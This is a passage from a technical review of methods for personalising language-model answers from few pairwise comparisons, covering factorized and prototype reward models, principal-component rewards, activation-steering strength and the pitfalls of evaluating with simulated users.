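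This approach works only if many people judge the same pairs, which they don't in most public datasets. The researchers therefore relied mainly on simulated users. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as liking long or short answers. The other was based on PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 real people. These people judged different conversations, so a language model filled in 50 people's preferences for each prompt.

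### Choosing what to ask

For a new user, the algorithm asks about the pair of answers whose difference in utility is most uncertain. Let d be the list of differences between two answers' base rewards, and let p be the predicted chance that the user prefers the first answer. The algorithm adds up what earlier questions revealed in a matrix:

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ

β is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. The next question uses the fixed-length direction d that maximizes dᵀH⁻¹d.

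Suppose β is 1 and the user has answered four questions, each comparing two responses that differed by 1 in detail and not at all in informality. If p was about 0.5 each time, each question added about 0.25 to the entry for detail, raising it from 1 to 2. The uncertainty is now 1/2 for detail and 1 for informality, so the next question should be about informality. If the user's choice had been 95% predictable, a question would have added only about 0.05.

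The algorithm then generates two answers that differ along the most uncertain direction, one on each side of zero. Each question therefore concerns a single direction in the space of base rewards, though that direction may combine several rewards. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

Once the system has the weights, it can personalise answers without retraining the language model or changing its activations. For example, it can generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest estimated utility.

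### Simulated users and 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues measured predictions by AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect prediction. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the factorized model's AUC was 10–15% higher than that of a single reward shared by everyone. A separate model trained from scratch for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to do as well as the factorized model. However, the users in the first dataset had opposite tastes by design, which put the shared reward at a disadvantage. They also differed in only seven ways, so this dataset couldn't show whether real preferences have so few dimensions.

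PRISM's participants had also written instructions telling a chatbot how to behave. In the simulations, answers that followed these instructions beat the standard answers 61.9% of the time. Answers personalised from five comparisons won 76.7% of the time, and those personalised from ten won 80.2%. A language model picked the winners, so the real participants might not have agreed.

The human study used base rewards learned from the 84 simulated users. Each of 28 volunteers chose between two answers 30 times. The algorithm estimated the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. The other 15 choices were between GPT-4o's normal answer and a personalised version, though the volunteer wasn't told this. Volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

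Base rewards learned from simulated users can therefore be useful to real people. But some of the 67% may have come from changes that nearly everyone would like, such as clearer formatting. Showing each volunteer answers tailored to someone else would test how much of the improvement came from personalization.

### Prototype users

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each user as a mixture of a few prototype users. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point in a learned space, as in Canal's work on food preferences. A new user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

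Suppose there are two prototypes, at 0 and 10 on a line. A user with a weight of 0.3 on the second has an ideal point of 3. If this user compares answers at 2 and 6, they should prefer the closer one, at 2. The midpoint between the answers is 4, so if the user chooses the answer at 2 without error, their weight on the second prototype must be below 0.4. Fitting a new user with two prototypes is therefore a search along a line segment.

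A second version replaces distance with a similarity score that depends on the prompt. Utility is then a weighted sum of base rewards, one per prototype. Chen's team tested this version with two prototypes on summaries of Reddit posts. After ten comparisons from each new user, it correctly predicted 91.6% of their choices, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. An earlier method that treated all new users alike predicted about 55% correctly.

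But the preferences in this test were assigned by a rule. Most users preferred the longer summary and the rest the shorter one, so the ten comparisons only had to show which group someone belonged to. In Shenfeld and colleagues' dataset of 84 simulated users, PAL scored 61% after 20 answers and reward factorization scored 85%. These figures are AUC according to the paper's text, but win rates according to its table caption.

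Chen and colleagues also proved that the number of comparisons needed from a new user can grow with the number of prototypes instead of the size of the embedding. The proof covers a version with a linear mapping and requires on the order of the square of the embedding's size in training users. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, that would be about a million people, though fewer may be enough in practice.

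### Principal components of preference differences

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 550,000 pairs of answers and subtracted the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. They then ran principal component analysis on the differences, without using any information about who made each comparison. Each component serves as a base reward, and a weighted combination of them is a Decomposed Reward Model.

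People's choices have little effect on the components. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the sign of their difference, but principal component analysis uses squares and products of the difference's coordinates, which stay the same. The choices affect the components only through the average difference, which the method subtracts before computing the components. The components therefore show how answers vary rather than what people disagree about.

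For a new user, the method measures how badly each component predicts a few of the user's comparisons (its loss) and gives better predictors more weight, in proportion to exp(−loss). A component with a loss of 0.3 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7, which is about the loss from random guessing.

Luo's team kept 100 components and tested them on comparisons from existing benchmarks, treating each category, such as humour or scientific rigour, as a user. When a small reward model supplied the embeddings, five comparisons per category raised average accuracy from 71.4% with a single shared reward to 90.0%. On RewardBench, 15 comparisons per category raised it from 73.3% to 81.4%.

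However, 100 random directions weighted in the same way reached 84.8% on the first benchmark and 78.7% on RewardBench, so most of the improvement on both benchmarks came from having many directions to choose from. With a larger reward model, principal components raised the shared reward's RewardBench score by only 1.4 percentage points. A benchmark category may also be easier to fit than a person, because a person may want humour in one conversation and rigour in another.

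The three methods need different information:

| | Reward factorization | PAL | Decomposed Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from existing comparisons | Base rewards that explain who chose what | A space and prototype users | Principal components of differences between answers |
| Information needed about the people who made them | Identities, and several people's choices on the same pairs | Identities | None |
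| Comparisons from a new user | 15 in the human study | 10 in the summary test | 5 or 15 |
| Weights fitted to the new user | About 6 were enough for PRISM | 2 in the summary test | 100 |

### Skipping questions with known answers

A system can also use a person's earlier choices to avoid asking questions whose answers it can already infer. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this by representing each answer with numbers for five specified qualities, which are correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and quality of reasoning. A language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the researchers rescale the scores to a range of 0 to 1.

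Each choice gives a direction, from the rejected answer's scores to the preferred answer's scores. The method assumes that the user would also like any combination of these directions, in any positive amounts. These combinations form a preference cone.

For example, suppose a user will give up some clarity for an equal gain in correctness, and prefers the clearer of two equally correct answers. If utility is a weighted sum, the weight on correctness must be at least as large as the weight on clarity, and neither can be negative. This again limits the angle of the weights to between 0 and 45 degrees.

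If a new answer is 0.5 more correct but 0.25 less clear than another, it has the higher utility at both 0 and 45 degrees, and so at every angle between them. The system can discard the other answer without asking the user. If the new answer were 0.25 more correct but 0.5 less clear, it would have higher utility at 0 degrees and lower utility at 45, so the user's choice would provide new information.

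For each prompt, the system generates eight answers and removes any that are almost certainly worse than another. From the rest, it picks the two whose relative scores vary most across the weights that are still possible. The user's choice updates both the cone and the language model. Unlike in reward factorization, the weights only help to choose which answers to compare, and the language model still has to learn from the user's choices.

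The system rejects a new choice only if it clearly contradicts all the weights still in the cone. Any other mistaken choice permanently rules out some of those weights, much as an early error in binary search rules out part of the range.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three language models with about seven billion parameters each, using another model, Kimi K3, as the simulated user. With the same number of comparisons, win rates on three benchmarks were 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points higher than when the system compared two ordinary answers to each prompt. When three other language models took turns as the simulated user, the gains were 0.6 to 1.6 points.

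Using a stronger model to score the five qualities raised the gains from 1.7 to 2.7 points on one benchmark and from 1.4 to 3.5 on another. Training made three passes over the prompts in batches of 64, but the paper doesn't give the total number of comparisons, so its results don't show how much the method would help someone who answers only a few dozen questions.

### Dimensions that people can read and edit

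If someone picks a film that is both funnier and more exciting than the alternative, a penalised regression gives some credit to humour and some to excitement, although only one of them may have mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let the person correct this guess. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and groups them into a small number of named dimensions, such as "emotional depth".
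2. The language model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores.
3. A regression finds the direction in a text embedding of 4,096 numbers that best predicts the scores for each dimension.
4. After each of the person's choices, the system lists what it infers about three of the dimensions. The person can remove an inference or, in another version, change its strength on a five-level scale.
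5. The system fits the person's weights to their choices, with a penalty for weights that differ greatly from the corrected inferences.

The representation is learned, but each dimension has a name. The researchers used ten dimensions and tested them on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices. The accuracy figures below come from repeatedly fitting the weights to all but one of a person's choices and predicting the one left out.

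| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Further gain from removing wrong inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Further gain from changing the strength of inferences | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Ten principal components predicted choices about as well as the named dimensions for films and slightly less well for dilemmas. Naming the dimensions therefore made the weights readable without reducing accuracy. Edits helped most after the first few choices, when the system had little other data. But a person had three inferences to check after each choice, which could add up to 60 extra judgments, so these results don't show whether editing is a better use of time than answering more comparisons.

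Participants preferred descriptions of their tastes that incorporated their edits, even in the film test, where removing inferences didn't improve accuracy. They may have liked seeing their own corrections, so their approval of a description isn't enough to show that it predicts their choices.

For answers from language models, Wojtowicz's team found 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. These captured only 6% of the variance between answers, about a seventh of what the best 15 directions would have captured. For films and dilemmas, the named dimensions captured about half of what the best directions would have. The team didn't test the 15 dimensions with people, so it is unclear whether they would predict choices between chatbot answers as well.

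### How many dimensions people need

In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on the PRISM data, accuracy improved little beyond six base rewards. The singular values of the training table levelled off at around the same number, so a designer could use them to decide how many dimensions to keep. However, each user gave 40 answers regardless of the number of weights, which may have been too few to estimate more than six. Describing people fully may therefore take more dimensions. A language model also supplied most of the preferences, which may have made people seem simpler than they are.

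For Decomposed Reward Models, accuracy levelled off only at about 100 components. This is consistent with the result with six, because the 100 components describe differences between answers, and answers can vary in many ways that people agree about. With three comparisons from a user, fewer than 100 components sometimes worked better, because there was less risk of giving weight to the wrong ones.

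How researchers collect data can also hide differences between people. Chen's team found that a single prototype was enough to outperform existing methods on a large dataset of choices between generated images. They point out that people judging images for such datasets often have to follow strict rules, so their choices reflect the rules as well as personal taste. When the team altered some of the images so that one group preferred red tones and another blue, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward.

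In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to describe the difference between two answers using a few of 32 features. They then used these features to predict which answer real people preferred. Across seven datasets, the predictions achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

In one dataset, people disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues fitted a personal weight for this one feature and left the others the same for everyone. After 16 conversations per person, this raised AUC by only 1.1%. They personalised just one feature to avoid tailoring answers to people's politics, so fitting more weights might have helped more. The gain is far smaller than those with simulated users who were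 designed to have opposite tastes.

### People the base rewards don't fit

Someone whose tastes differ from those in the training data may care about a quality that no base reward measures. Suppose a user cares equally about detail and informality and twice as much about accuracy, but the base rewards measure only detail and informality. If the three qualities vary independently and by the same amount, the best possible cosine alignment is √2/√6, or 0.58. If the qualities are also normally distributed, the fitted model would predict at most 70% of this person's choices, even if they never made a mistake and answered any number of comparisons.

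PAL also can't represent a person outside the range of its prototypes, because it places each person at a weighted average of them. With prototypes at 0 and 10, it would place someone with an ideal point of 14 at 10 or below. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive. Reward factorization allows negative and large weights, so it can represent tastes more extreme than those in the training data, as long as they concern the same qualities.

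Choosing informative questions doesn't reveal a missing quality. If two answers have the same base rewards but one is more accurate, d is zero and so is the calculated uncertainty. Reward factorization would never choose that pair, although such pairs can expose a missing feature, as with the robot's movements. The preference cone method would also never choose a pair of answers with equal scores on all five qualities.

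## Steering strength as a single control on a language model

Reward factorization fits weights to a person and uses them to choose among a language model's answers. Activation steering instead changes how the model writes. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, its activations. The designer adds a fixed vector to these numbers in one or more layers while the model writes:

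h → h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is a direction associated with some quality, such as formality, and α is the steering strength. A positive α makes the answers more formal, up to a point, and a negative α makes them less formal. The model's weights stay the same, so the designer can change α from one answer to the next. But steering requires access to the activations, so most researchers study it in open models.

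### Finding the direction

To find v, the designer runs examples with and without the quality through the model, then subtracts the average activations without it from the average activations with it. If formal examples average (3, 1) and informal ones (1, 2), v is (2, −1), and a strength of 0.5 adds (1, −0.5). The representation is learned, because v comes from the model's activations, but the designer chooses which quality the examples contrast, so the axis has a name from the start.

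Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared this average difference with principal components and with the weights of a classifier trained to tell the groups apart. They proved that adding the average difference brings the negative examples as close as possible to their positive partners, measured by squared distance. Principal component analysis of the differences can miss this direction because it subtracts their average first. They also tested seven behaviours, such as refusing requests, on a Llama chat model. Steering with the average difference was the most accurate method for all seven, making the model choose the intended answer 62% to 90% of the time.

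### Searching along the strength

Once v is fixed, each value of α gives a different version of the model, so the versions form a line, like the images on a generator's slider. A person could compare answers written at two strengths, and golden-section search could use their choices to narrow the range that contains their favourite strength. Starting from a range of −100 to 100, five error-free comparisons would leave a range 18 wide.

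Comparing texts adds a source of noise, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two answers written at the same steering strength may recommend different restaurants, and the person may pick an answer because they know the restaurant. Showing several answers at each strength would reduce this noise but require more reading.

### Steerable Chatbots

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, let people control the steering strength in several ways. GPT-4o wrote 50 to 80 sample answers for each end of five scales, such as budget to luxury. The researchers trained a logistic regression at each layer to separate the two sets and used its coefficients as v. They steered Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, within a range that automatic tests had shown to preserve answer quality. Users saw this range as −100 to 100.

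Fourteen people used a different chatbot for each of four tasks: planning gifts, a holiday, restaurant meals and recipes. Each task involved one scale, on which they had rated their own preference from 1 to 10 beforehand.

- **Prompt** had no steering, so users had to describe what they wanted.
- **Select** had a slider for the strength.
- **Calibrate** asked users to choose between answers written at two strengths before the conversation began.
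- **Learn** adjusted the strength from users' messages, for example moving towards budget when someone complained about prices.

Calibrate is the closest to a line search. If a user slightly preferred answer B, for example, it moved the strength for A halfway towards B's. After two or three rounds, it used the average of the two strengths.

This rule works if the user's utility falls equally fast on both sides of the peak, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the two strengths start at −100 and 100, and someone's favourite is 20. Their utility falls by 1 for each point below 20 and by 2 for each point above, because they dislike overspending. Their utility is therefore −120 at −100 and −160 at 100, so they choose −100. The other strength then moves to 0, and the search can no longer reach 20, although golden-section search still would.

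| | Select | Calibrate | Learn | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the strength and the user's stated preference | 27.8 | 41.4 | 50.1 | – |
| Strength on the correct side of zero | 86% | 86% | 57% | – |
| Correlation between the answers and stated preferences | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Number of people who rated it most likely to use again | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

If preferences were spread evenly over the scale, using a strength of zero for everyone would give an average gap of about 50, so Calibrate's 41.4 is only a small improvement. Part of the gap may come from errors in the ratings.

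Calibrate's answers matched users' stated preferences best, but the answers had almost no correlation (0.04) with the strength Calibrate had chosen. Users had evidently typed corrections. For example, one participant's calibration settled at −75, towards budget, but they then repeatedly asked for more luxurious gifts. The correlations are less certain than the number of answers suggests, because they include several answers from each conversation.

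People who liked Select wanted direct control, while those who liked Learn found it natural to explain their preferences in conversation. Others felt judged by Learn's guesses or wanted to edit them. Calibrate suited people who thought their tastes were stable and preferred to set the strength once. One participant compared it to an eye test. Another found a number on a slider hard to interpret, and liked that Calibrate asked about examples instead of using a word that the user and the chatbot might define differently.

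Average ratings for satisfaction, control and likelihood of use didn't differ significantly between the steered chatbots and Prompt. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that Prompt was a weak baseline because it didn't help users describe their preferences.

### Why the best strength may be in the middle

People may prefer a moderate amount of a quality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a direction that made a chatbot warmer and more eager to form a relationship. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths from −1 to 1 for four weeks of conversations. On average, people rated moderately relationship-seeking chatbots as the most engaging and likeable. In a separate test, coherence changed little over this range, so incoherent text doesn't explain why ratings peaked at moderate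 strengths.

Each person used only one strength and gave ratings instead of comparing options, so the peak describes the group, and some individuals may prefer an extreme. Preferences also changed with use. Relationship-seeking chatbots scored 11 points higher for engagement than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. A strength chosen in the first session may therefore be too high a month later.

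Steering too strongly also makes a model incoherent, probably because its later layers receive activations unlike any they processed in training. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. As the strength rose, most behaviours first became more pronounced and then less so, while coherence and relevance fell almost to zero. Even someone who wanted as much of a quality as possible would therefore usually prefer a strength below the maximum. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, also lost coherence at high strengths when steering was uniform.

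A designer can find the usable range before asking anyone for comparisons. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a binary search between 0 and 10 for the strength that gives a chosen level of automatically scored coherence. Ten halvings narrow the search interval to less than 0.01. Each halving tests only one strength, because the algorithm assumes that coherence keeps falling as strength increases. Utility may rise and then fall, so finding its peak requires comparing different strengths.

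### One direction and 21 tutors

Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, used a single direction to imitate 21 human maths tutors. Each tutor i has a personal strength δᵢ, and α sets the overall strength:

h → h + αδᵢv

They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on real tutoring conversations so that it replied like an average tutor. They then paired each tutor's real replies with the model's and adjusted v and the personal strengths to favour the real ones. Training used the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reply's utility equal to the increase in its log-probability from steering. If steering doubles the probability of the real reply and halves that of the model's, the formula gives the real reply a 0.8 chance of being preferred. The method always treats the real reply as the preferred one, so nobody judged the pairs.

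In the middle 80% of each conversation, steering raised the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated and real replies from 0.385 to 0.426. A language model judged the steered reply closer to the tutor's style than the unsteered one 58.7% of the time. In the opening turns, which were mostly greetings, steering lowered similarity from 0.392 to 0.321. Raising α from 0.3 to 1 increased the judge's preference for steering, but the overlap in wording was greatest at α = 0.5.

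In the paper's examples, the tutor with the lowest personal steering strength was encouraging and explained each step. Tutors with intermediate strengths gave brief corrections, and the tutor with the highest strength focused on finishing the task.

However, the personal strengths may have contributed little. Their logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.106, so most were probably within about 11% of the average. They also had to be positive, so the method couldn't steer the model in the opposite direction for any tutor, although some tutors are presumably warmer than average and others colder. The shared direction may therefore mostly describe how human replies differ from the model's. Giving every tutor the same strength would test this, but Lee and colleagues compared their method only with the unsteered model.

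### The limits of combining directions

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing styles on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used language models to judge style and coherence, and for each style they chose the steering strength that expressed it most while keeping the average coherence score at 75 or higher out of 100.

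Some styles were much easier to steer than others. Bullet points and a formal tone were among the ten most effective in both models, while rhymes and screenplays were among the ten least effective. The researchers had tuned the strengths on short general questions, and many styles were weaker in emails and especially in summaries. A user who chose a strength while asking for advice might need to choose again for summaries.

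Subbiah and colleagues then combined two directions in five ways. The table shows how far the average style score fell compared with using each direction alone, and how coherent the combined output was.

| Method | Qwen: fall in style score, coherence | Llama: fall in style score, coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap between directions, then add | 28.5, 36.8 | 15.7, 56.0 |
| Apply in different layers | 26.6, 40.5 | 18.9, 47.7 |
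| Average at their individual strengths | 29.9, 47.9 | 19.9, 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1, 97.0 | 25.7, 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1, 75.9 | 22.7, 87.6 |

Only the equal-length methods kept coherence above 75. With four directions, most methods no longer expressed the styles at all. Averaging causes part of this decline, because when the overall strength is fixed, each of four equal-length directions gets a quarter of the total, instead of the half it would get with two. Coherence rose as the researchers added directions. They suggest increasing the overall strength with each added direction, which means tuning another setting.

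Bo and colleagues had more success in a preliminary test with two directions, one for cuisine and one for whether suggestions suited children or adults. Both worked as intended, with slightly weaker effects at high strengths. But they chose the pair that overlapped least and used only automatic measures of the effects. Song, Han and colleagues (2025) say in *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* that their method can align a model with several preferences at once. But the task they describe is steering towards one of many preferences, which doesn't require combining them.

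### Adding one direction after another

Of these systems, only Calibrate set the steering strength from people's comparisons, and it varied one direction at a time. The tutor study and the tests of limits show that the control exists, but they don't show whether people could find their preferred settings by comparison.

Setting several strengths one after another, as in coordinate descent, could easily miss the best combination. Suppose a user's utility is a + b, where a and b are the strengths of two directions, and the text remains coherent only while a² + b² is at most 1. With b at 0, the first search raises a to 1. Any increase in b would now make the text incoherent, so the second search leaves b at 0, and searching over a again changes nothing. Utility stays at 1, although setting both strengths to about 0.71 would give about 1.41. The guarantee for coordinate descent doesn't cover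 limits like this one.

Searching along the diagonal, where a equals b, would find the best setting in this example. If the user cared more about one quality than the other, the best mixture would be different, so the search would also have to compare mixtures at the same overall strength.

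## How the methods are tested and how far their results compare

Bo and colleagues could check Calibrate's settings against ratings people had given beforehand. Most other researchers had no such ratings, so they used different measures and compared their methods with different alternatives.

| What was searched or predicted | Representation | Dimensions | One line at a time? | Who answered | Measure | Baseline |
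|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of situations | Learned | 1 to 300 | No search | Online workers | Held-out accuracy | Fine-tuned BERT-large |
| Two-class classifiers | Specified | 1 | Yes | 10 people | Held-out accuracy | None |
| Classifiers with three or four classes | Specified | 2 to 11 | Yes | Simulated users | Error in the weights | None |
| Favourite foods | Learned | 4 | No | Simulated users | Distance from the ideal point | Random questions, two older methods |
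| Exoskeleton gaits (LineCoSpar) | Specified | 6 | New gaits come from one line | 6 people | Choice of the final gait | Random gaits |
| Avatar faces | Learned | 4 to 16 | Yes | 14 people, simulated users | Ratings, closeness to a target | All components together, random faces |
| Wheel designs | Learned | 5 | No | 40 people, simulated users | Match to a target | Nine original parameters |
| Robot handovers and gestures | Learned | 4 and 6 | No | 14 people | Ratings | Two other search methods |
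| Chatbot answers (reward factorization) | Learned | About 6 in simulation | One direction per question | 28 people | Choice of the final answer | GPT-4o's usual answers |
| Films and moral dilemmas | Learned | 10 | No | 899 people | Held-out accuracy | Ten random directions |
| Steering strength (Calibrate) | Learned | 1 | Yes | 14 people | Gap from the stated preference | Slider, learning from messages, no steering |

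Results from different rows are hard to compare. Exoskeleton wearers preferred LineCoSpar's gait to random gaits 83% of the time, while volunteers preferred reward factorization's answers to GPT-4o's usual answers 67% of the time. GPT-4o's usual answers are already good, so they are harder to improve on than random gaits.

Only the avatar study among these had people search the same space both one component at a time and with all components at once. But each person made a different avatar with each method.

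### Simulated users with a known utility

Researchers can run hundreds of sessions with simulated users and change one thing at a time, such as the number of dimensions. A method that fails with simulated users is unlikely to work with people.

Success in simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulated user often has the same embedding and choice model as the algorithm. In the main simulation by Dennler and colleagues, each user's utility was a weighted sum of the coordinates being searched, and the user's rankings followed the probabilities the algorithm assumed. The simulation therefore didn't test how the algorithm handles preferences that depend on features missing from the embedding, users who prefer a value in the middle of an axis, or users who change their minds.

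In another simulation, a neural network with random weights represented each spacecraft landing as four numbers. CMA-ES-IG reached an alignment of 0.921, although the network had not been trained on what people care about. The algorithm could find a preference defined by those four numbers, but they might not capture a real person's preference.

The choice model can also make a test too easy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone chooses an option with utility 5 lower than the alternative's only 0.7% of the time. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the rate rises to 5.6%. A search that never revisits its early steps would then go badly wrong about eight times as often.

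One remedy is to simulate the answers with a different model from the one the algorithm assumes. *ResponseRank* (2025), which learns how strong preferences are, simulates answers with two models. One extends Bradley-Terry with response times. The other is a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough.

Simulating a realistic group is even harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal the mix of preferences in a group whose members differ. Suppose half the group ranks three answers A, B, C, the other half ranks them C, B, A, and each person compares only one pair. Each answer wins half its comparisons, which would also happen if everyone chose at random. Having each person rank all three would distinguish this group from one that chose at random, because nobody in this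 group would rank B first.

### When part of a preference lies outside the embedding

Suppose an embedding records only some of the features a person cares about. We can split the person's preference vector w into a part inside the embedding, w_in, and a part outside it, at right angles to w_in. If w has length 1 and 20% of its squared length is outside the embedding, the squared length of w_in is 0.8.

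A method that searches the embedding can only produce estimates that lie inside it. The best of these points in the same direction as w_in, so the highest possible alignment with the person's true preference is

(w · w_in) / (|w| |w_in|) = 0.8 / √0.8 ≈ 0.89

Now suppose the researchers test the method with a simulated user whose preference vector is w_in. The same estimate then has a perfect alignment of 1, even though it is 26.6 degrees from the real person's preference and more comparisons can't bring it any closer.

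If options vary equally in all directions and their differences are normally distributed, the model would predict only 85% of this person's choices, even if the person never made a mistake. Researchers can expose the problem in simulation by giving the simulated user preferences over more features than the algorithm has access to, then measuring how well the learned preferences align with the user's full preference vector.

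It is hard to tell how much of a real person's preferences an embedding omits. The named dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues found for films, wines and moral dilemmas account for only about 14% to 17% of the variance between options, but people may not care about most of the rest.

### Three kinds of test with people

Researchers can test these methods by showing someone a target and asking them to find it. The task has a known correct answer even when the person's utility is unknown, so it is a good way to compare search spaces or algorithms. In simulations by Owaki and colleagues, a method that learned from choices found target wheels better than random proposals did in all three spaces tested.

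However, matching a picture is different from deciding what one likes, and we can learn little from it about the experience of designing something. Owaki and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chan and others in which an optimiser helped novice designers find better solutions but made them feel less in control and less able to express themselves.

The highest accuracy a model can reach on unseen comparisons depends on how consistent the person is. If someone chooses the option they like better 80% of the time, even a perfect model predicts only 80% of their choices. If they answered the same questions twice and their mistakes were independent, they would give the same answer 68% of the time. Repeating some questions therefore helps show how much a model's accuracy could still improve.

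Test results also depend on which pairs are used. Two random options are often far apart, so a model may correctly predict most choices between such pairs and still be wrong about which option is best. A test should also include pairs of options close to the predicted favourite.

Asking people whether they prefer the final result to an alternative comes closest to measuring what a designer wants to know. It also captures features missing from the embedding, if people notice them. But people may choose for reasons unrelated to personalisation. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people chose among four chatbots' opening replies, and each additional 100 characters raised the odds of choosing a reply by 57%. A personalised model could therefore win just by writing longer answers.

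Ratings of the process, as in the study of robot handovers and gestures, don't measure how good the final movements are. The researchers could also have asked people to compare the three algorithms' final movements, because the study's interface had a button that played the movement with the highest estimated utility.

### Language models that play people

Studies of chatbots often replace people with a language model that plays a particular person. Unlike the simulated users above, the model has no known utility function, so researchers can't calculate regret. They have to check whether the model answers as the person would.

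In *PRISM-X*, the largest of the recent comparisons described here, 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM data returned two years later and talked to four chatbots. One was a generic model, one was fine-tuned on everyone's preferences, one was fine-tuned both on everyone's preferences and to the individual user, and one received a written description of the user. *PRISM-X* then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from their profile.

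GPT-4o and people gave the four chatbots almost the same overall popularity (correlation 0.98). But GPT-4o picked a given person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it read the person's real conversations instead of holding its own, it was right 40.1% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

Agreement on averages is little help in testing personalisation, because a simulation can reproduce a group's choices without any information about its individual members. After the opening replies, people chose the four chatbots 31.8%, 28.5%, 22.0% and 17.7% of the time. A program that picked at random with these probabilities would reproduce the group's ranking in a large sample but match a particular person's choice only 26% of the time.

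GPT-4o also favoured whichever chatbot came first. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. People ranked the chatbot in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. If a line search always showed the lower setting first, this bias would push the estimate towards the lower end. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order, and note that there are more advanced simulators than their GPT-4o role-play.

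*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two algorithms that infer a writing style from a user's edits. With GPT-4o as the user, both improved on ordinary summaries after one example. With 30 people, one algorithm did not improve significantly over the session. The other did, but its users had mostly just deleted sentences, so the researchers didn't trust the result. They concluded that neither algorithm was worth using.

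That conclusion is uncertain because each group had only 8 to 13 people, and the researchers had excluded 34 of the 64 who finished. GPT-4o and people differed more clearly in how they edited. GPT-4o's edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. GPT-4o's style was also more extreme and more consistent, which made its preferences easier to infer.

Giving a language model examples of a person's earlier choices helps only somewhat. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), such examples raised the average score for imitating individual evaluators from 0.452 to 0.480 on harmlessness and from 0.496 to 0.510 on helpfulness. Random selection scores 0.333, and the averages include settings that worked poorly.

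*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports 61.6% accuracy in predicting buyers' pairwise choices from their earlier ones. Accuracy was above 50% for 79.2% of buyers, but random guessing would put roughly half of them above 50%. The paper suggests using such predictions for preliminary checks, which seems reasonable, but they are too inaccurate to replace a person's own answers in a search.

### Missing baselines

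In the published reviews of multiclass metric elicitation from NeurIPS (2019), a machine learning conference, one reviewer objected that the experiments had no simpler method as a baseline. The reviewer suggested comparing two random options, then comparing the winner with another random option, and so on. After reading the researchers' response, the reviewer still considered the experiments weak.

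This baseline can be surprisingly good in one dimension. Ten error-free comparisons find the best of 11 random options. On a line from 0 to 1 with utility −20(t − 0.3)², that option is on average about 0.04 from the peak, and its utility is 0.06 below the maximum. Golden-section search gets within 0.01 of the peak, but someone whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model would prefer the peak to an option with utility 0.06 lower only about 52% of the time.

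In six dimensions, random options do much worse. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the peak is in the centre, the best of 11 random options is typically about 0.48 from the peak. If utility again falls by 20 times the squared distance, that option loses about 4.5 in utility, a difference the person would notice 99% of the time. Researchers should therefore test random questions at each number of dimensions.

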